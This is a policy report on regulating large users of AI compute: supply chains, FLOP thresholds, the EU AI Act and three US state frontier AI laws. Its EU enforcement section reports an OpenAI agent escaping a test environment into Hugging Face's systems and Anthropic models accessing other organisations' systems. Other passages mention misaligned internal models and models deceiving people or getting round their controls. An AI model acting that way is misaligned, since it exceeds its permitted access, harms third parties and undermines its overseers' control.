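# Regulating large users of AI compute: nations, firms, data centres or customers

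## Compute, its large users and the units a rule can attach to

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Specialised chips supply most of it, and the most capable models need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips working together, which few organisations can afford. Governments that want some control over advanced AI have looked at controlling compute, because chips, buildings and electricity are easier to find and count than code or ideas.

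A rule on large users of compute can attach to a training run (the computation that produces one model), a firm, a data centre, a cloud company's customer or a nation. The rule's regulatory unit is whatever it counts and places a duty on. Choosing a unit is difficult because the firm that owns the chips is often not the firm that uses them, and the data centre may be in a country where neither firm is based.

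### From the chip to the end customer

The supply chain for AI compute begins with a chip designer, very often the US company Nvidia. A server builder assembles the chips into machines, and a data-centre operator houses, powers and cools them. Chips networked to work on one task form a cluster. A compute provider, usually a cloud company and often also the data-centre operator, rents out the computing power. The most important tenant here is the developer, a firm that trains AI models. A finished model runs on the same chips or on others, and end customers reach it through an app or through software that another firm has built on top. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers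 Group, a club of exporting states.

Some firms cover several steps. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out part of its capacity and trains its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them.)

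The seller, owner and user of AI chips can be separate companies in different countries, as a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, shows. US export controls keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China, but in March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance would use about 36,000 of them in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, a server company named Aivres would supply the machines, and Aolani Cloud would own and run the cluster, worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reported that a Singapore venture-capital firm was among Aolani's founding investors, and that ByteDance wanted the compute for research outside China and for its customers worldwide. A rule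 on American chip exports would apply to Nvidia's sale, a rule on Malaysian buildings would apply to Aolani, and only a rule on tenants would apply to ByteDance. The plan was legal under the export rules of the time, which dealt mainly with where hardware was shipped.

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a similar chain in Europe. The chips were in Norway, the operator was the British company Nscale, and the customer on paper was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly. Anyone checking that customer would have had to trace its ownership to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain.

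Even the training of one model can cross borders. Jacobs, citing the Financial Times in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, reports that parts of the large training runs for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models took place in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, on clusters owned by non-Chinese operators.

### Training and inference

Training is computation that creates or changes a model. It includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on the results. Inference is computation that runs a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own use. The same chips can generally do both.

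Several laws set their thresholds by training compute alone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the regimes of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had a duty that applied to inference. This approach made sense when a few laboratories defined the state of the art with a few very long training runs.

A rule that attaches only to final training runs now leaves out a great deal of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development. Most of the research and development half probably went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produce models, as it had in 2024. If so, final training runs took less than a quarter of the total.

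Capability also increasingly comes from compute used at inference. A developer can get more out of a model by sampling many answers and choosing among them, letting it reason for longer, or placing it in a loop where it uses tools. Ansari suggests that a model using more compute at inference might reach a given capability with a hundredth of the training needed by a model that answers in one pass. The ratio is illustrative, but it shows how a developer could stay below a training threshold and still release something the threshold was meant to catch. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen.

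Regulating inference raises its own problems. A training customer rents a large cluster for weeks, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them from other software, and monitoring these intrudes on users' privacy. Compute providers may be able to help without reading anyone's messages. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic technical data, most of which providers already hold, are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure how much compute a customer has used. They leave open how well such methods would work against a customer trying to disguise the work.

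### FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster.

Nvidia's H100 chip is the common unit of comparison. Its speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives its peak as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers; on 16-bit numbers, the peak is half that, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. US export controls use a measure that adjusts for this difference, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at either length (1,979 × 8 or 990 × 16).

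To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak speeds from data sheets, and real workloads may run better on one chip than another.

No large cluster runs at its peak for weeks on end, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. A plausible assumption for rough sums is 40% of peak. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working on one training run at 16-bit precision then gives:

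- Speed: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster passes 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which would halve the 29 days at the same 40% utilisation. A threshold in total FLOP without adjusting for precision counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although a 16-bit operation counts for twice as much in TPP.

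### Who holds the compute in 2026

Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its holding was chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

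The leading developers use less than these figures might suggest. For December 2025 Epoch AI's central estimates, in H100-equivalents, are:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's developer, formerly xAI): 0.62 million

The order at the top is uncertain because the range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five developers account for about 6.1 million, roughly 38% of the compute running at the time. The rest is used for many purposes, including cloud work for other customers and choosing the advertisements and posts that people see on Google's and Meta's services. Regulating the largest owners would therefore cover far more than advanced AI. A rule that applied only to these five developers would not cover most of the world's AI chips.

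These are the largest single sites in Epoch AI's data as of late November 2026. Data on their users comes from a separate Epoch AI table.

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
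| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

At four of the five sites, a developer other than the owner uses the chips. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene, but Abilene computes faster, so which one ranks higher depends on whether the threshold uses megawatts or computing speed.

On the assumptions above, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days if the whole site worked on one run, though operators don't necessarily use a site that way. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any fixed threshold in a rule will cover more sites each year. There are fewer very large sites outside the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

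All these figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its database of sites covers 46% of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a range from 30% to 79%. That is a wide range for a regulator that wants to apply rules to individual data centres.

### Reporting, licensing and caps

A rule can place three kinds of requirement on the unit it regulates. Reporting requires the unit to inform the state, licensing requires it to get permission first, and a cap limits the amount of compute allowed. All three usually come with a threshold that exempts small users.

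Reporting requirements are the easiest rules to start with. Toner and Fist, who drew lessons from expert workshops in the summer of 2023, called measures to improve the government's view of the most advanced models "shovel-ready". They thought it was too early to require licences to train such models, because good practice in managing the risks was immature, agencies lacked the staff to judge applications, and a heavy burden might push developers to build systems in ways that escaped the rules. Best practice may have advanced since 2023, but a licensing office still needs a standard for refusing applications.

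Belfield arranges the instruments in steps of increasing strictness. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as for a rocket launch. The largest data centres would also send usage reports to auditors, so that auditors would notice an unannounced run.

A cap is attractive because it requires no judgement about whether a particular project is safe. However, it requires an accurate and continuous count of all the compute in the unit it applies to. A reporting regime is still informative with a 10% error, but under a cap, a firm or country just below its limit will contest every chip counted.

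### Six tests for a unit

A good unit should first track risk, so that more of it means more of the danger the rule is meant to prevent. Training compute is a reasonable candidate because, as Toner and Fist note, it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. Belfield adds that governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, whereas they can have information about compute in advance. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that US policy settled on compute because it is measurable. Training FLOP, cluster size and chip performance became the triggers, although the worry was about effects in the world. Both points seem right. A regulator can use compute to decide early where to look, but it is weak evidence of what the regulator will find. Data centres and nations track risk even less closely, since much of the world's AI compute serves advertising.

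The next criterion is visibility, or whether the state can observe the unit without taking the regulated party's word for it. A large data centre's cooling equipment, backup generators and substation show up in satellite images, though the tenant's identity is often secret. Chips are easier to trace to owners than to buildings. A training run has no comparable visible features. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European, American and British regimes all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

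Users can also avoid a threshold by splitting their activity. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and many people respond by breaking a large sum into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expected AI developers to find similar workarounds once a compute threshold became burdensome, and they warned that strict rules on big clusters could push training onto scattered or less advanced chips that are harder to regulate. Every unit a rule can attach to has a version of this problem. A developer can spread a run over several providers, a firm can create subsidiaries, and a customer can open more accounts. Even a data centre's boundaries can be unclear. Epoch AI groups buildings with a common owner or operator if they lie within roughly 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them, but a legislator would need a more precise definition.

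A duty also needs a person or company that a regulator can question and fine. Training runs and buildings, unlike firms, are not legal persons, so a rule about them must name the developer, the owner or the operator, who may be separate parties. Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI points out that some of the compute it attributes to one technology company belongs partly to outside investors through joint ventures and special-purpose companies. Aolani stressed that its customers own none of its chips and have no claim on them.

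Whether a rule can reach across borders depends on its legal basis. The territorial principle lets a state govern what happens on its soil. The nationality principle lets it govern its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so it can regulate data centres abroad through the companies that operate them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure this reach using 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, and 56% among projects with a reported AI purpose. More than two thirds of all the projects involved another country's companies or government in some role. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for compute, its data end in 2024, and the researchers could identify no operator for 53% of the projects.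 They also caution that a legal claim does not guarantee control, because several states can claim the same site and a company may not cooperate.

Last, a unit should cover inference. Counting chips or measuring a cluster's speed does this automatically, since the hardware is the same whatever it runs, but counting the operations used to train a model leaves inference out. A customer-based rule covers it only partly. The rule can cover a developer that rents a cluster to serve its models, but the millions of people and programs that query those models are the developer's customers, and the compute provider may have no record of who they are.

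## The training run: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify which models need the closest supervision. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into their products. If training such a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market or society. The provider, which is the firm that puts the model on the market and usually its developer, then takes on extra duties. The term does not cover compute providers, on which the chapter places no duties.

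### Two thresholds

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. Some models above the threshold are excluded, such as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information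 to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists some of the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

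### Notification, duties and appeals

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, the stage that builds a model's general abilities. A provider may therefore have to notify before the model exists. It gives its estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how it calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute, because later training can push the total over.

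The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out four further duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse

These duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission takes to start with pre-training. The fourth duty also covers the data centre, so a developer that rents its cluster would presumably have to write security requirements into its contract. Firms that release their models for anyone to download are exempt from some of the lower tier's documentation duties, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk class. None of these duties requires a developer to get a licence or limits how much compute it can use.

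The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. The provider must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It would submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way, and ideally details of the model's design and data. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that the model still poses. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission informs it that the argument has been accepted, and it must notify again if the facts later change substantially. The provider of a model that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

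These arguments should become easier to win over time. The threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, but "most advanced" refers to the state of the art when the provider notifies the Commission. As leading models grow, a model slightly above the threshold falls further behind them. The Commission also takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold.

### How to count a training run

The Act counts "cumulative" compute. The Commission interprets this as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release, with some exceptions.

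| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded data |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Tests that only measure the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
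| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10. By the same logic, the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning should count.

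The exception for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, is large. A developer could train a very large model, use it only internally and distil it into a small model for sale. The small model's training compute would include the compute used to generate any private data for it, but not the compute used to train the large model. It is less clear whether the large model would itself fall under the Act. That depends on whether the Commission treats this internal use as placing the model on the market.

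Providers can estimate the total from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation, as in the 29-day example in the previous section. For many large language models, a simpler formula works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold.

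The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% in either direction. A provider could in good faith estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10²⁵, and so not notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision.

### When another firm modifies the model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. The Commission did not want each of them to become a provider, so it counts a firm as the provider of the modified model only if the firm's own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

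Suppose an American developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes its weights. A German company downloads it and trains it for another 35 days on 10,000 H100s, at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

- Compute used by the German company: 10,000 × 3.0 million seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Threshold if it knows the original compute: 6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Threshold if it cannot find out: 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

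In the first case, the company is below the threshold and does not become a provider. In the second, it is well above the threshold, so it has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, although it has done the same work. If it had trained for 60 days instead of 35, it would have used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would be a provider in both cases.

The German company can therefore use more than 10²⁵ FLOP without notifying anyone, while a firm that used the same amount to train a new general-purpose model would have to notify. Smaller modifications can also take a model past 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original. Read literally, the guidelines require neither firm to notify, though the Commission could still designate the model.

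The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the one-third test, but it expects the test to matter more as firms spend more on modifying models. It also leaves some cases open. For example, when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The Commission takes into account who controls the weights.

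### Reach across borders

Article 2 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The location of the chips does not matter. If ByteDance trained a model above the threshold on Aolani's cluster in Malaysia and offered it to Europeans, ByteDance, not Aolani, would have to notify the Commission. A developer could train a far larger model in a French data centre and have no obligations to the Commission under this chapter if it kept the model off the EU market.

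The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include downloads, cloud services, chatbots, phone apps and access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there.

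A developer cannot avoid the Act merely by selling through another firm. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Korean firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. The American developer is the provider under the Act, unless it has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU, in which case the Korean firm becomes the provider. The EU therefore has leverage over foreign developers, but only those that want access to European customers.

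### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties a year after they took effect. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

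The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, external testing and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. As Mondaq describes them, neither set dealt with how providers count their compute.

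A harder case followed in October. During a cybersecurity test in July, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems. The AI Office asked both companies for details. The legal difficulty, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains, is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that it does apply once a model escapes its test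 environment and affects the EU market.

The dispute matters for any rule that uses the training run as its unit. The threshold can alert the Commission to a model months before release, but if the safety duties only begin at release, the Commission can do little about what the model does in the meantime. The guidelines support the Commission's position because they count pre-training as the start of a model's life, while the research exemption supports the companies' position. A court may have to decide. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission might open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission itself said that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

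The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act.

### The argument over training thresholds

The main attraction of a training threshold is that, as Belfield pointed out, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, compute is also harder to manipulate than other technical measures and more closely correlated with performance than the number of parameters or the amount of data.

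A threshold also spares small developers. Toner and Fist saw this as an advantage for competition, since the most compute-intensive models of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs less. On the assumptions used above, it takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups, but a well-funded start-up could exceed it. Some US state laws set their threshold ten times higher.

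Critics object that the threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and that both proxies can become less reliable. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it should catch. As chips get cheaper, the threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary developers. An early draft of a California bill tried to correct for the first problem by also covering models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The final draft, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dropped that clause and tried to correct for the second problem by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train.

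Reasoning at inference time is a more serious problem, because it can raise a model's capability without further training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the threshold would capture reasoning models unless the Commission interpreted "cumulative" compute quite broadly. The guidelines issued six months later include fine-tuning and private synthetic data, so much of the work of teaching a model to reason should count, but the compute that the finished model uses to answer questions does not. Ansari cites a stronger objection by Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

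Caputo also objects to the word "model", because much of the risk may come from systems and agents, which can combine several models with tools and other software. The guidelines add up training compute when a developer merges the weights of several models, but not when separate models work together. A developer could build a system from five models, each trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none would reach the threshold. It is unclear how often such systems would rival a single large model, but a rule based on training runs would miss those that did.

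Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and reply that the threshold is a first filter. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside the threshold, and Erben and colleagues propose a method for measuring cumulative compute and updating the EU's threshold. The Act can accommodate both proposals. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presented 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial threshold, and the Commission can change it without new legislation from the EU's Parliament and member states.

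This reply is convincing as far as training is concerned. Flagging too many models creates some paperwork, and providers can contest the result. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the Commission has to find it before designating it, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission. The lower tier helps somewhat, since providers of general-purpose models must generally record their training compute and the AI Office can request that record, but the Office first needs a reason to ask.

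## The firm: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

A law can also impose duties on the company that trains AI models, regardless of which models it trains or whether it releases them. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on large AI developers that partly follow this approach, but all three still use training compute to decide which companies to cover.

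### The case for regulating the developer

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House's science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The figure is an illustration, and a legislator could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a second test. By their count, five to ten American firms were building the most advanced systems at the time.

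The argument is partly practical. Like the critics of the EU's threshold, they expected training compute to become a poorer proxy for capability. Legislators without technical training can understand spending more easily than compute, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. If dangerous capabilities triggered the law instead, developers would have a reason not to test for them.

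They also argue that much of the risk comes from the company as a whole. For example, a developer might discover a much cheaper way to train powerful models but guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it. A rule about the developer's own models would not address that failure, or a failure to notice a saboteur on the staff. Other risks come from combining models. A developer might own a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. The two would be dangerous together, even though each could look acceptable alone.

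An unreleased model can also do harm. A developer might use its best model internally to trade on financial markets, train the next model or watch for intruders. If that model were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developer did not intend, the fault could spread to everything it helped build or protect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of regulating uses. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions affected people's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users are also badly placed to deal with some of the worst risks, such as a model that learned during training to deceive people.

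The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would require developers to disclose their riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities they had found. A stricter law could require written risk procedures, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

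A developer under such a regime could report at regular intervals on all the models it was training, storing or running, and separately before any major decision. The law would then not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, as the European Commission does with its one-third rule.

### What the three states require

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original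 version covered models trained with more than $100 million of compute. The final version dropped that test and followed California's rules on coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

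The three laws share most of their wording (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Each defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. On the assumptions used earlier for H100s, a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

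Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. A research subsidiary with no sales therefore counts as large if its parent company's revenues were above the threshold.

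Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The laws define that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large frontier developers have further duties:

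- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models used only inside the company
- summarise their risk assessments, and the part outside evaluators played in them, when they release a model
- send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months

The main differences are in deadlines, registration and auditing.

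| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test, with affiliates | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement of identity and owners | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
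| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must see unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and large developers share the cost of running the scheme.

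Lawyers describe the overall result differently. Levi and colleagues call it a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a de facto national standard. The second description seems more accurate, because a developer that meets Illinois's requirements will have done most of what the other two states require, though it will still file separately in each.

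The penalties are light. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, whereas the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. The main penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers, so a state's attorney general cannot use them to fine a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident, even though concealment is illegal in all three states.

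The definition of an incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody. California's law was already in force, but OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if its agent had deceived the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

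### Where the compute threshold remains

These laws cover a company only once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so they combine a rule on firms with a rule on training runs. Three hypothetical companies show how the laws' coverage differs from that of the $1 billion spending test.

| | Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly AI research spending | Group revenue | State laws | Spending test |
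|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Company B | 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | None | Basic duties | Covered |
| Company C | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $300 million | $40 billion | All duties | Not covered |

Company A trains many medium-sized models and might combine them into powerful systems. Company B, a start-up with rich investors and no product yet, could own the most capable model in the world and use it only internally without having to publish a framework or send the state any summary of internal risks. Company C, a retailer with a modest AI laboratory, has more duties than Company B. Revenue is a fair measure of which companies can afford compliance staff, but research spending would be a better guide to where advanced work is happening.

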